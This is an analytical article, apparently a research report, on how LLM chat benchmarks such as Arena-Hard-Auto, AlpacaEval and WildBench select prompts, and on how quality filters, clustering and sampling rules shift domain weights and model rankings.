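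The clustering settings therefore affect which prompts pass the filter. Suppose a cluster has 40 prompts about SQL, of which 30 score 6 and 10 score 3. Its mean is 5.25, so it passes a threshold of 5 but fails a threshold of 6. If HDBSCAN had put the 10 lower-scoring prompts in their own cluster, the other 30 would have a mean of 6 and pass both thresholds.

### Conflicting accounts of the thresholds

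The builders have described the filter in at least four ways. The April 2024 LMSYS blog post that introduced the benchmark gives one description. The June 2024 version of the paper gives two, a short overview and a more detailed account. The version that Li and colleagues published at ICML in 2025 gives yet another set of thresholds.

| Account | Rule for prompts | Rule for clusters | Clusters left | Final draw |
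|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post, April 2024 | No minimum given | Mean of at least 6 | 250 | 2 prompts from each |
| Paper, June 2024, overview | No minimum given | Mean of at least 6 | No number given | Equal numbers from each |
| Paper, June 2024, details | Drop scores below 5, then check the rest with a stronger model | Drop means below 3 | Over 500 | 500 prompts at random |
| Paper, 2025 | Drop scores below 6 | Drop means below 5 | Over 500 | 2 prompts from each of 250 random clusters |

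The detailed account from June 2024 describes two passes. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored all 75,000 prompts and removed the weakest prompts and clusters. GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger and more expensive model, then scored the rest. Only 33.8% of prompts scored 5 or more in the first pass, so at most about 25,000 reached GPT-4-Turbo. This saves money, but good prompts that GPT-3.5-Turbo scores too low never reach GPT-4-Turbo.

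The example clusters don't fit some of these rules well. With a minimum mean of 6, the physics and OpenCV clusters would both fail. With a minimum of 5, OpenCV would pass, and physics has a mean of exactly 5. With a minimum of 3, even the cluster on US presidents would pass, although the question about 1975 would fail the rule for individual prompts.

It also seems unlikely that 250 clusters reached a mean of 6 on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a 7 to only 0.2% of prompts, or about 150. In a cluster with a mean of 6, every prompt that scores 5 needs another that scores 7 to offset it. If the 250 clusters were of average size, they would hold about 4,700 prompts, and about 97% of those would have to score 6 or more. The means in the blog post probably came from GPT-4-Turbo's scores, or were calculated after the weaker prompts had been removed from the clusters.

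The 2024 and 2025 accounts may describe the same run if the builders dropped every prompt scoring below 6 before choosing the 250 clusters. Every remaining cluster would then have a mean of at least 6, so the clusters that the 2025 version describes as randomly chosen would also match the blog post's description. The builders must, however, have applied the 2025 version's minimum mean of 5 to the full clusters, because it would remove nothing after the prompts were dropped. This is only a possible reconciliation, and it doesn't explain the first-pass thresholds of 5 and 3.

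The differences affect what the benchmark represents. If only 250 clusters passed, a topic is missing because its prompts scored too low. If more than 500 passed and the builders picked 250 at random, about half of the suitable topics are missing by chance. With exactly 500 eligible clusters, two random draws would share only about 125 clusters. The overall mix of topics would vary less between draws. If 60% of the eligible clusters were technical, the technical share of a random 250 would usually be within about four percentage points of 60%.

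The June 2024 account describes drawing 500 prompts at random from all the eligible clusters, which would give large clusters more prompts than small ones and leave some with none. The *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset lists a cluster for each of its 500 prompts, so readers can check how many came from each cluster. The list omits the clusters that failed the filter, so readers can't use it to reconstruct the filter.

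### How reliable the quality scores are

To check the annotator, GPT-4-Turbo, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro label 200 random prompts. They treated the majority vote as the correct answer, and GPT-4-Turbo matched it 85.6% of the time. The check involved no human labels, so it measures agreement among language models. If all four models label a textbook integral as having a real-world application, the annotator's label counts as correct even if it is wrong.

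With an accuracy of 85.6%, the labeling could also miss many qualifying prompts, because the threshold is so close to the maximum score. If that figure applies to each criterion separately and errors are independent, a prompt that truly meets six criteria would score 6 or 7 only about 45% of the time. Real errors probably concentrate on borderline prompts, so clear cases should do better.

Averaging scores over a cluster reduces random errors but can leave a bias. Under the same assumptions, prompts that truly meet six criteria would have an average score of about 5.3, because the annotator could miss any of those six but wrongly add only one. A cluster of such prompts could therefore fail a minimum mean of 6 no matter how many prompts it contained, which makes a minimum of 5 easier to defend.

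There is better evidence that the quality score is useful. Li and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each score and compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4's win rate rose with the quality score. They saw a similar trend for Claude 3 Sonnet against Claude 3 Haiku, and for Mistral Large against Mixtral.

The margin of error for 50 prompts can be as large as ±14 points, so the test supports the general trend but not a cut-off at exactly 6. Each comparison also paired a model with a clearly weaker one, so prompts that widen those gaps won't necessarily rank two similarly strong models correctly. In another test, the finished benchmark separated models better than prompts drawn at random from the same log did, but that comparison changed both the filter and the clustering.

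### How the filter shapes coverage

GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 17.9% of the 75,000 prompts, or about 13,400, a score of 6 or more. The share was similar, at roughly 20%, when Li, Chiang and Dunlap used Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the larger set. Such a pool is much larger than a 500-prompt benchmark needs. The restriction on topics is more severe, because all the prompts come from 250 of the 4,000 clusters that HDBSCAN found, or about 6%.

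Arena-Hard-Auto is therefore diverse only within the part of the log that meets the criteria. Li and colleagues describe its prompts as mostly well-defined, technical problem-solving queries. They acknowledge that the seven criteria might not cover every important quality and could favour technical fields, and that the annotator could add its own bias.

The criteria favor technical prompts. Problem-solving and technical accuracy are typical of programming, mathematics and engineering, and a prompt that lacks both cannot score 6. Some medical and legal questions can meet the standard, but most requests for advice, conversation, recommendations or fiction cannot.

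Drawing the same number of prompts from each cluster doesn't correct this, and it may make it worse if programming already has many narrow clusters. Suppose 1,200 of 4,000 clusters are about programming, and 15% of them pass the filter, compared with 2.5% of the other 2,800. Programming then has 180 of the 250 eligible clusters, so it makes up 72% of the benchmark, although it had 30% of the clusters before the filter.

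Human votes give some support to the idea that Arena-Hard-Auto measures a narrower skill than general chat. Li, Chiang and Dunlap created a Hard Prompts category on the Arena leaderboard from prompts that scored 6 or more. They didn't cluster these prompts, and users' votes determined the ranking. Arena-Hard-Auto's confidence agreement was 89.1% with the overall English ranking and 92.0% with the ranking for hard English prompts. The gain is small for a comparison of 20 models, but it is in the expected direction.

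This selection suits developers who want to compare strong models on difficult technical work, but measuring general chat quality requires a different filter. A developer could apply the threshold within each broad category, keeping the best fifth of writing prompts and the best fifth of coding prompts. The writing prompts would need their own criteria, such as originality or a demanding combination of constraints. The filter would then remove weak prompts without also determining how much of the benchmark is about code.

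### Wild-Hard-Auto and the cost of annotation

Li and colleagues also applied BenchBuilder to WildChat, the chat log that WildBench's prompts come from. They started with 150,000 prompts, obtained 185 clusters and took two prompts from each of the best 125. The result, Wild-Hard-Auto, has 250 prompts, half as many as Arena-Hard-Auto.

In the final step, the builders kept the highest-quality clusters for Wild-Hard-Auto, whereas for Arena-Hard-Auto, according to the 2025 account, they chose at random among the clusters that passed. Ranking the clusters makes the selection less random. It also strengthens any preference built into the criteria, because topics that barely pass lose their places to topics that pass comfortably.

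Wild-Hard-Auto and WildBench both draw their prompts from WildChat but select them differently. WildBench's builders tried to preserve WildChat's mix of task categories, while Wild-Hard-Auto includes two prompts from each selected cluster, regardless of the cluster's share of the traffic.

Running BenchBuilder on a second log is a useful test, because a pipeline tuned on Arena prompts might not have worked on other prompts. Li and colleagues used the same seven criteria for both benchmarks, so the test does not compare those criteria with an alternative.

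Li and colleagues put the cost of annotation at about $500, or $45 with an open model. Even the higher figure is only about what it costs to test 25 models at $20 each. A builder can therefore afford to score the log several times, with different annotators or different wordings of the criteria, and check whether the same clusters pass. The disagreements between the published accounts would matter less if this showed that the choice of threshold hardly changed the benchmark.

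### Version 2.0 and the benchmark in 2026

The original Arena-Hard-Auto, version 0.1, used a GPT-4 model from March 2023 as its baseline. On LMSYS's April 2024 leaderboard, the best model scored 82.6 against that baseline, which left little room for later models to score higher.

Version 2.0 contains a set of 500 hard prompts, such as open-ended software engineering problems and mathematics questions, and a set of 250 creative-writing prompts, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Each set has its own leaderboard, with scores adjusted for style.

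The separate creative writing set fills the most obvious gap in version 0.1. The original filter was unlikely to select such prompts, since a typical request for a story scored 3 out of 7. Separate leaderboards also keep the 500 hard prompts from outweighing the 250 writing prompts in a single average. Some models rank differently on the two leaderboards. GPT-4.5-preview beat GPT-4.1-mini on creative writing, 68.7 to 50.0, but trailed it on the hard prompts, 44.4 to 51.3.

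The available documentation doesn't show whether the builders clustered prompts again for version 2.0. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection page doesn't describe a selection method, and the description of 250 clusters with two prompts each refers to the original 500-prompt benchmark. Version 2.0 may therefore not have the same spread of topics, and its writing prompts may not cover genres evenly.

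LMSYS advertised frequent updates in 2024 and hoped to release new benchmarks often. According to the collection page, the data last changed on 1 May 2025. As of December 2026, the prompts have been public for at least 19 months, long enough to enter the training data of newer models. BenchBuilder can produce a new set for a few hundred dollars, but somebody has to run it and persuade developers to switch.

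Researchers still use version 2.0, but their setups vary. For its creative-writing test, *SPARD* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge and o1 as the baseline. The paper cites a 98.6% correlation with human rankings, but Li and colleagues reported that figure for the 500-prompt benchmark built with BenchBuilder, so it doesn't show that the 250 writing prompts rank models as people would.

*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has the judge rate creativity, relevance and language quality from 1 to 10. The usual Arena-Hard instructions have the judge write its own answer before looking for mistakes in the two answers it is comparing, which works better for a physics problem than for a poem. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varies these instructions systematically across eight setups that combine different criteria, output formats and statements of scope. Two papers can therefore use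 the same Arena-Hard prompts but report results that are not comparable, because the judge, the baseline or the scale differs.

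## How sampling rules weight domains and tasks

Arena-Hard-Auto samples the same number of prompts from each cluster it selects. Other sampling rules could take more prompts from larger clusters or fix the number of coding prompts in advance. Each rule gives the domains different weights, even when the clusters are the same, and this changes the order in which some pairs of models rank.

### The score as a weighted average

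When every prompt counts equally, the domain weights enter a model's score as follows:

score = Σ w(d) × r(d)

Here w(d) is the weight of domain d and r(d) is the model's win rate on its prompts. The gap between models A and B is an average of the same kind:

gap = Σ w(d) × (a(d) − b(d))

If model A leads model B by five points in every domain, it leads by five points overall, whatever the domain weights are. The weights affect the gap only when A's lead varies between domains, and they can reverse the ranking only when each model leads in at least one domain.

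In this invented example, 10,000 logged prompts form 100 clusters. Coding prompts fall into many small clusters, as programming prompts did in the Chatbot Arena analysis.

| Domain | Prompts | Clusters | Prompts per cluster | Model A wins | Model B wins | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3,000 | 60 | 50 | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Writing | 4,000 | 20 | 200 | 40% | 55% | −15 |
| Everyday questions | 3,000 | 20 | 150 | 45% | 50% | −5 |

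### The weights under each rule

A sampling rule determines how many prompts each cluster contributes to the benchmark. A domain's weight is the share of the benchmark's prompts that come from its clusters.

Proportional sampling draws from each cluster in proportion to the number of prompts it contains. A domain's weight is therefore its share of the log, w(d) = N(d)/N, where N(d) is the number of prompts in the domain and N is the number in the log. The number of clusters doesn't affect this weight, so coding gets 30% whether it has 60 clusters or 6. With these weights, model A scores 0.3 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 45 = 47.5, and model B scores 52.0.

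Equal draws take the same number of prompts, m, from every cluster. A domain with K(d) of the K clusters gets m × K(d) of the m × K places in the benchmark, so w(d) = K(d)/K. Its weight no longer depends on how many prompts it has. Coding gets 60% of the benchmark because it has 60 of the 100 clusters, although users sent more writing prompts. A scores 53.0 and B scores 51.0, so the ranking reverses. With two draws per cluster, each coding prompt has a 4% chance of selection (2 in 50) and each writing prompt has a 1% chance (2 in 200).

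A compromise is to give each cluster places in proportion to the square root of its size, as Tsymboi and colleagues did with T-Tech's request templates. If all the clusters in a domain are the same size, each holds N(d)/K(d) prompts, and the domain's places are proportional to

K(d) × √(N(d)/K(d)) = √(N(d) × K(d))

Square-root sampling makes a domain's weight depend equally on its number of prompts and its number of clusters. Coding gets 44.6% of the benchmark, A scores 50.2 and B scores 51.5. The square root is an arbitrary choice, and a fourth root, which is closer to equal draws, would put A ahead by 51.6 to 51.2.

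Fixed quotas set the number of prompts for each named category. A category's weight is its quota, q(d), divided by the sum of all quotas. With equal quotas for the three domains, A scores 48.3 and B scores 51.7. The clustering affects only which prompts fill each quota, but splitting a category still raises its combined weight, as with Jung and colleagues' three technical categories. If coding fills three of five categories with equal quotas, its weight returns to 60% and A leads again.

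| Rule | Coding | Writing | Everyday | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to prompts | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 47.5 | 52.0 |
| Equal quota per domain | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Square root of cluster size | 44.6% | 29.7% | 25.7% | 50.2 | 51.5 |
| Equal draws per cluster | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 53.0 | 51.0 |

Proportional sampling is the natural choice for a score meant to predict how satisfied the log's users would be. Its main weakness is that small clusters get few prompts or none. A 500-prompt benchmark drawn from 4,000 equally large clusters has only one prompt for every eight clusters. Proportional sampling also takes many prompts from the largest clusters, and *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) points out that near-duplicate prompts in a cluster add little information after the first.

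Drawing the same number of prompts from each cluster is good for finding unusual prompts, but the resulting average is hard to interpret because its weights come from the clustering settings rather than user behavior. Quotas have the advantage that the builder must state the weights, so readers can disagree with them.

*Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (2020) defines "cluster sampling" as choosing some of the groups at random and taking everything in them, which differs from drawing from every cluster. If the 2025 account of Arena-Hard-Auto is right, its builders combined the two methods by choosing clusters at random and then drawing from each. A domain's expected weight is still its share of the clusters that passed the filter.

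### Finer clusters raise a subject's weight

Under equal draws, a builder can change the winner without touching the prompts. In the example, writing and everyday questions have 40 clusters between them, so if coding has K clusters, its weight is K/(K + 40). Writing and everyday questions share the rest equally, and A's lead is

10 × w − 10 × (1 − w) = 20w − 10

where w is the weight of coding. A leads when w is above one half, which means when coding has more than 40 clusters.

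| Coding clusters | Weight of coding | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| 40 | 50% | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| 60 | 60% | 53.0 | 51.0 |
| 120 | 75% | 55.6 | 50.6 |

Changing HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size could easily shift the number of coding clusters from 60 to 20 or 120. The number of writing clusters would also change, but not necessarily by the same factor.

A quality filter changes the weights again, because only the clusters that pass it contribute prompts. Suppose a filter like BenchBuilder's leaves 45 coding clusters, 4 writing clusters and 1 everyday cluster. Drawing equally from each cluster then gives the three domains weights of 90%, 8% and 2%, so A scores 58.1 and B scores 50.4. A's 7.7-point lead comes almost entirely from coding, and B would lead by 4.5 points on a sample that matched the log.

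### Reweighting the scores

A builder who knows each domain's real share of the log, W(d), can correct for unequal sampling by weighting each prompt by W(d)/w(d), where w(d) is the domain's share of the sample. This method, called post-stratification, gives the same result as calculating each domain's win rate separately and averaging those rates with the real shares as weights.

With equal draws from all 100 clusters, each coding prompt gets a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, each writing prompt a weight of 2, and each everyday prompt a weight of 1.5. A's score returns to 47.5 and B's to 52.0, as with proportional sampling. The benchmark keeps its wide spread of topics, and the number of coding clusters no longer affects the average.

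*How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) shows the method in another field. The researchers needed a sample from about 8.4 million pairs of program fragments, which they grouped by what the code does. When they divided 385 places in proportion to group size, 20 small groups rounded to zero, so they added one pair from each, for a total of 406. In the analysis, they weighted every group by its true share, so the small groups had no more influence on the result than their size justified.

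A benchmark builder can follow the same steps if every prompt has a domain label. The cluster labels in LMArena's Arena-Hard-Auto dataset are enough to calculate the benchmark's own weights, but the real shares must come from another source.

Reweighting becomes unreliable when a domain has almost no prompts left. After the filter in the example, drawing two prompts from each of the 50 surviving clusters gives 90 coding prompts, 8 writing prompts and 2 everyday prompts. To restore everyday questions to 30%, each of the two must count 15 times. If A performs exactly as expected on coding and writing, its total is 64 with two everyday wins, 49 with one and 34 with none, compared with a true figure of 47.5.

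A standard survey formula expresses the loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 100 reweighted prompts are equivalent to about 15 equally weighted ones. Without the filter, the loss is much smaller, and the 200 prompts drawn from all 100 clusters are equivalent to about 143. Reweighting cannot restore a domain that has no prompts left.

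The surviving prompts may also be atypical of their domain. An everyday question that meets six of BenchBuilder's seven criteria probably looks more like an engineering problem than like most everyday questions, and counting it 15 times doesn't make it more typical. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) notes that choosing test items by difficulty biases the average score relative to the whole set. Its selection methods often separated systems into more statistically distinct groups than random sampling did, so a selected sample can be better for ranking systems but worse for estimating their average scores.

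A partial remedy is to reweight by difficulty as well as by topic. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people, then discarded rewrites that had lost necessary information. Because this removed different questions for each style, they used k-means to sort the original questions into ten groups by the models' average performance, then reweighted the remaining questions to restore the original mix of difficulty. A benchmark builder could do the same within each domain, but only if both easy and hard prompts remain after filtering.

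The better solution is to guarantee every domain a reasonable number of prompts before reweighting. Increasing the everyday prompts from 2 to 30 would reduce each one's share of the score from 15% to 1%.

### Which share counts as the real one

Reweighting also requires deciding whether to count prompts or users. If one developer sends 300 coding prompts in a day and 100 other people each send one everyday question, the developer accounts for 75% of the prompts but only about 1% of the users.

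WildBench (Lin et al.) keeps only the last conversation from each device, because prompts from the same person may call for similar skills. This moves it partway towards counting users instead of prompts. It also discards prompts with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to another prompt. Both steps reduce the weight of heavy users and repeated requests, and the effect on the subject mix depends on who those users are. If developers send more prompts per person than other people do, for example, the weight of coding falls.

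The real share can also depend on the model that people are using. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) distinguishes between comparing two models on the same prompts and comparing each on the prompts that its own users come to send. The gap in the second comparison has two parts:

gap = Σ W_B(d) × (a(d) − b(d)) + Σ (W_A(d) − W_B(d)) × a(d)

Here W_B and W_A are the domain shares among each model's users. The first part is A's lead over B on the prompts that B's users send, and the second comes from the difference between what A's users and B's users ask.

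We can apply this to the invented log if we assume B's users produced it. A trails B by 4.5 points on those prompts. If B's users switched to A, found it was good at code and sent more coding prompts until coding made up 60% and the other domains 20% each, the second part would add 5.5 points. A would then win 53.0% of the time with its users, against B's 52.0% with its own.

*When Both Sides Adapt* shows that the larger the gap between two models on the original prompts, the more users' prompts must change before the ranking reverses. So when two models are closely matched, even a sample that exactly reproduces last year's traffic may favour the wrong one.

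### What AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard contain

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, two widely used chat benchmarks, have very different domain weights. Lin and colleagues sorted the tasks in both into 12 categories and found that more than half of AlpacaEval is information seeking, with 6% coding and 3% mathematics. Coding and debugging make up over 57% of Arena-Hard-Auto.

If we use these two coding shares in the invented example and divide the rest equally between writing and everyday questions, A leads by 1.4 points with Arena-Hard-Auto's share and trails by 8.8 with AlpacaEval's.

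Lin and colleagues criticise AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto for failing to mirror what users ask, and they present WildBench as more balanced. The criticism is fair if the aim is to match real use, but AlpacaEval took its tasks from older instruction datasets, so it had no user traffic to match. Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts did come from a log, and their technical slant results largely from the quality filter and from drawing equally from each cluster.

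Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different classification in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, labelling AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto by subject. General chat dominated AlpacaEval, with some coding and mathematics and few questions on medicine or law. In Arena-Hard-Auto, they found too many coding prompts, about 30% general chat and again little on specialist subjects. The two classifications aren't strictly comparable, but together they leave little more than a tenth of Arena-Hard-Auto for mathematics, medicine, law and finance combined.

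### Categories defined by hand

Raju and colleagues at the AI company SambaNova Systems responded by choosing categories first and then looking for prompts to fill them. They picked five subjects (medicine, law, finance, mathematics and coding) and eight languages (Arabic, Hungarian, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Slovenian, Thai and Turkish). A general category covers everything else, bringing the total to 14 categories.

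Their pool combined Chatbot Arena conversations with about a dozen other datasets, including exam questions, medical research questions and summaries of US bills. They built the test set in four steps:

1. They labelled a small seed set of prompts by hand and computed embeddings with e5-mistral-7b-instruct, a multilingual model.
2. For each unlabelled prompt, a nearest-neighbour classifier found the 40 closest seed prompts and counted their categories.
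3. If the neighbours disagreed too much, the prompt went to the general category. The measure of disagreement was entropy, −Σ p × log p, where p is the share of neighbours in each category, and the threshold was 1.5.
4. They sampled 100 prompts from each category, removed nonsense and prompts of more than 5,000 words, and added prompts to any category that had fewer than about 90 to 100.

A prompt with 30 neighbours in law and 10 in finance has an entropy of 0.56 (using natural logarithms) and goes in the law category. A prompt whose neighbours are spread evenly over five categories has an entropy of 1.61 and goes in the general category. The general category therefore contains ordinary chat, unlisted subjects and questions that combine several subjects.

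The main advantage over unsupervised clustering is that the builder can choose the categories they care about. Law gets a category even if HDBSCAN would have scattered legal questions across other clusters, and coding gets the same quota however many dense regions it forms. But the classifier can't add a category for a subject nobody thought of. A large group of prompts about farming would go into the general category and share about 100 places with everything else there.

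The final set has 1,573 prompts, or about 112 per category. Because the categories are nearly equal in size, the eight language categories make up about 57% of the overall score, the five specialist subjects about 36% and general chat about 7%. This weighting suits a company that needs to know how models handle Hungarian or legal questions. The mix is unusual for a single measure of chat quality, and adding or removing a few languages would change it considerably.

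For the test, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with its own. Raju and colleagues told it to penalise answers in the wrong language, because it had sometimes preferred a detailed English reply to a correct Hungarian one. They also told it to focus on correctness, since it had favoured long explanations over better code. They then compared three benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's human ranking of ten models:

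| Measure | Raju and colleagues | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 84.4% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Confidence agreement | 84.4% | 75.5% | 64.4% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.915 | 0.187 | 0.297 |
| Brier score | 0.042 | not available | 0.094 |

The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probability that one model ranks above another, so lower is better.

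The new set does better on every measure, but ten models make only 45 pairs. It separated 38 of them and Arena-Hard-Auto separated 36, so the two sets differ by two pairs in separability and by about four in confidence agreement.

The correlations are doubtful. A confidence agreement of 75.5% means that Arena-Hard-Auto put at least 34 of the 45 pairs among the ten models in the same order as Chatbot Arena. Even if the other 11 pairs were reversed in the way that lowers the correlation most, the Spearman correlation would still be about 0.4, so 0.187 can't describe the same ranking. Li and colleagues reported a correlation of 93.2% for Arena-Hard-Auto with 20 models.

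The same problem appears when GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 70B are the judges. The correlation was 0.0787 for all three, although confidence agreement was 77%, 76% and 67% respectively. Raju and colleagues attribute the drop to a few reversals, such as Gemma 2 27B moving above Gemini 1.5 Flash, but three swaps between neighbours would leave the correlation at 0.96. The correlation figures probably contain a calculation error, so confidence agreement is the better guide. Confidence agreement still fell by about 8 to 18 points when these models replaced GPT-4o, so the result depends heavily on the judge.

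The experiment also can't show that equal quotas caused the improvement, because Raju and colleagues changed the subject mix, the number of prompts, the judge's instructions and the reference model together. Their benchmark has three times as many prompts as Arena-Hard-Auto, which by itself should separate more pairs of models. GPT-4o was the judge, the reference and one of the ten ranked models.

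Similarity to the subject mix of Chatbot Arena's users probably doesn't explain the differences in agreement. Raju and colleagues ran their classifier on Arena conversations from April to June 2023 and found a mix much like that of AlpacaEval, which had the lowest agreement of the three.

The category scores are more useful than the overall average. With roughly 100 prompts per category, win rates separated 69% of model pairs in medicine, the lowest share, and 78% in Slovenian and general chat, the highest. Someone choosing a model for a law firm can look at the law score alone. Readers can also apply their own weights to the 14 win rates, which makes the choice of sampling rule much less important.

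### Sampling rules in newer test sets

Newer test sets differ widely in how they divide their prompts among domains and tasks. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, a set of real chats for testing software that detects false or inconsistent answers. *CG-Probes* (2026) uses questions that patients typed into a Czech cancer centre's website. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) and *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) concern AI agents that carry out coding or office tasks.

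| Test set | Groups | Sampling rule | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthenHallu, by Ren and colleagues | 24 k-means clusters | Proportional to cluster size | 400 dialogues |
| *CG-Probes* | 134 topic clusters | Quotas by grade, with a limit per cluster | 400 queries |
| Trace2Eval, by Shi and colleagues | Labels on six scales | Quotas proportional to traffic | 129 tasks |
| *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* | Categories of real use | Newly written tasks, matched to usage | 80 tasks in the coding part |

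AuthenHallu is the clearest example of proportional sampling from clusters. Ren and colleagues started with a million conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and kept about 48,000 English dialogues with exactly two exchanges. They clustered the first and second questions separately, then dropped the clusters about stories or code, because annotators can't easily judge such answers as true or false. They divided a sample of 400 among the remaining clusters, which held about 25,600 dialogues, in proportion to cluster size. A cluster of 2,062 dialogues therefore received about 32 places (2,062/25,600 × 400).

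The sample is therefore proportional to the filtered pool, not the original log. Coding and fiction have almost no weight, however common they were in the log. That is sensible for a test of factual errors, but it affects the headline result that 31.4% of the question-and-answer pairs contained a hallucination. The rate was 60% for mathematics and number problems, so a different mix of topics would have given a different overall rate.

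Ren and colleagues also filled each cluster's quota with the dialogues nearest its centre rather than random ones. This gives clear examples of each topic but leaves out unusual requests, so even a topic with the right weight may look more uniform than it was in the log.

*CG-Probes* relies less on topic clusters. Language models graded patients' queries on several scales, and a sampler chose queries to reach a target number at each grade, with a limit on how many could come from one cluster. The grades set the weights, and the limit only stops a popular topic from filling a quota. Some grades were so rare that the builders had to create new queries. These synthetic queries, which an oncologist reviewed, make up 110 of the 400 in the final set and about 97% of those at the top grade on one scale. Synthetic prompts can fill a domain that sampling and reweighting cannot, but the score then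 partly reflects queries a language model generated rather than ones patients asked.

Shi and colleagues had the hardest matching problem because they wanted their sample to match the traffic on six attributes at once, including the type of task, the technical field and the user's role. They labelled 14,603 coding sessions and set out to choose 300. For each category, they multiplied its share of the traffic by 300 and rounded down, then gave any remaining places to the categories with the largest remainders. For example, with ten places and shares of 47%, 33% and 20%, the categories first get 4, 3 and 2 places, and the last place goes to the first category because its remainder, 0.7, is the largest.

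One session counts towards a quota on every scale, so a separate draw for each scale wouldn't work. Shi and colleagues repeatedly chose the session with the highest value of

Σ max(target − chosen so far, 0) / max(target, 1)

where the sum runs over the session's categories on the six scales. A category with 10 of its 40 places filled adds 0.75, and a full one adds nothing. The sampler therefore prefers sessions that fill several gaps at once.

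They checked the result with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It equals the fraction of the sample that would have to change category to match the traffic. For the 300 chosen sessions, the distance ranged from 0.006 to 0.023 across the six scales. For three pooled versions of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.79. Bug fixing made up 67% of SWE-bench but only about 14% of both the labelled traffic and the sample.

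These distances are for the 300 candidates. Shi and colleagues then screened out tasks that were too easy, unclear or impossible to reproduce, which left 129 in the final benchmark. They still aimed to match the traffic shares, but screening for difficulty can make the mix differ from the traffic, as BenchBuilder's filter does. About half of the coding sessions had no label for task type, so the match on task type covers only the other half.

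Total variation is also a useful warning for chat benchmarks because it limits how far the domain weights can move a model's score. The change can't exceed the distance multiplied by the gap between the model's highest and lowest domain win rates. In the invented example, equal draws are at a distance of 0.30 from the log and model A's win rates span 20 points, so its score can move by at most 6 points. It moves by 5.5. After the filter, the distance is 0.60, so the limit rises to 12 points, and the score moves by 10.6. Model B's win rates span only 5 points, so its score can move by at most 3 points even after the filter.

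*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* bases its weights, but not its prompts, on real use. Its builders analysed how people use Tencent's tools, then wrote new tasks to match the mix of categories, request types and difficulty. Because they didn't reuse any real prompts, they can publish every task without exposing users' data. This method can match the weights closely to real use, but how realistic the tasks are depends on the people who write them.

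## How the topic mix changes model rankings

LMArena's votes are the best evidence of how much a different topic mix would change the ranking of real models. Jung and colleagues ranked 53 models using all the votes in their data, which users cast between April and July 2025, and then ranked them again within each of their 53 middle-level categories.

### What the votes are about

About 30% of the prompts concern programming and AI, so developers' preferences count heavily in the overall ranking. The data also include the 205 "strawberry" prompts and over 1,000 bare greetings. The two replies to a greeting often barely differ, yet users picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% in the data as a whole.

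Jung and colleagues warn that the greetings add noise and that repeated questions can distort rankings. Both effects on the overall ranking must be small. Greetings make up less than 1% of the votes, so even if users chose between the replies at random, a model that wins 60% of its other comparisons would drop only to about 59.9%. The strawberry question accounts for about eight comparisons per model. The 30% share of programming and AI could change the order far more.

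### Rankings within categories

Jung and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between each category's ranking of models and the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was lowest for simple queries (0.76), web front ends (0.70) and data processing (0.60). A single "coding" category would hide some of this variation, because models rank almost the same on server questions as on the whole log but quite differently on data processing.

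None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues had a language model read the answers and explain why the winners won. Correctness and precision with structured data came up repeatedly in its explanations of Claude's wins. These explanations are weak evidence of why users chose those answers, since the model was given the winner and had to supply a reason.

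In mathematics, minimax-m1 rose from 19th overall to first, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Jung and colleagues tested such jumps with a z-score, which divides the gap between a model's win rate in one category and its win rate elsewhere by the gap's standard error. Minimax-m1's z-score in mathematics was above 8. Across all 2,809 combinations of 53 models and 53 categories, chance alone would produce a highest score of about 3.6, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance.

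The results for single clusters are less certain. minimax-m1 won 95% of its comparisons on algebra questions (z = 5.43) and 92% on advanced number theory (z = 4.16). If it wins about half of its comparisons elsewhere, these scores imply only about 36 decided votes in algebra and 25 in number theory. Across 400 clusters and 53 models, a z-score as extreme as 4.16 should occur by chance about 0.7 times. The number theory result is believable mainly because the model also did well in the rest of mathematics.

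A category ranking gives one subject all the weight, so realistic changes in the topic mix have smaller effects. Suppose a model leads a rival by 3 points overall but trails by 10 points in data processing, which makes up 2% of the votes. The rival would catch up only if data processing rose to about 25% of the votes.

### Small samples and smoothing

A model with five wins and no losses in a category has a win rate of 100%, which would put it first on almost no evidence. Jung and colleagues therefore left out ties and smoothed the win rates with a Beta-Binomial model, which in effect adds some imaginary votes to each record:

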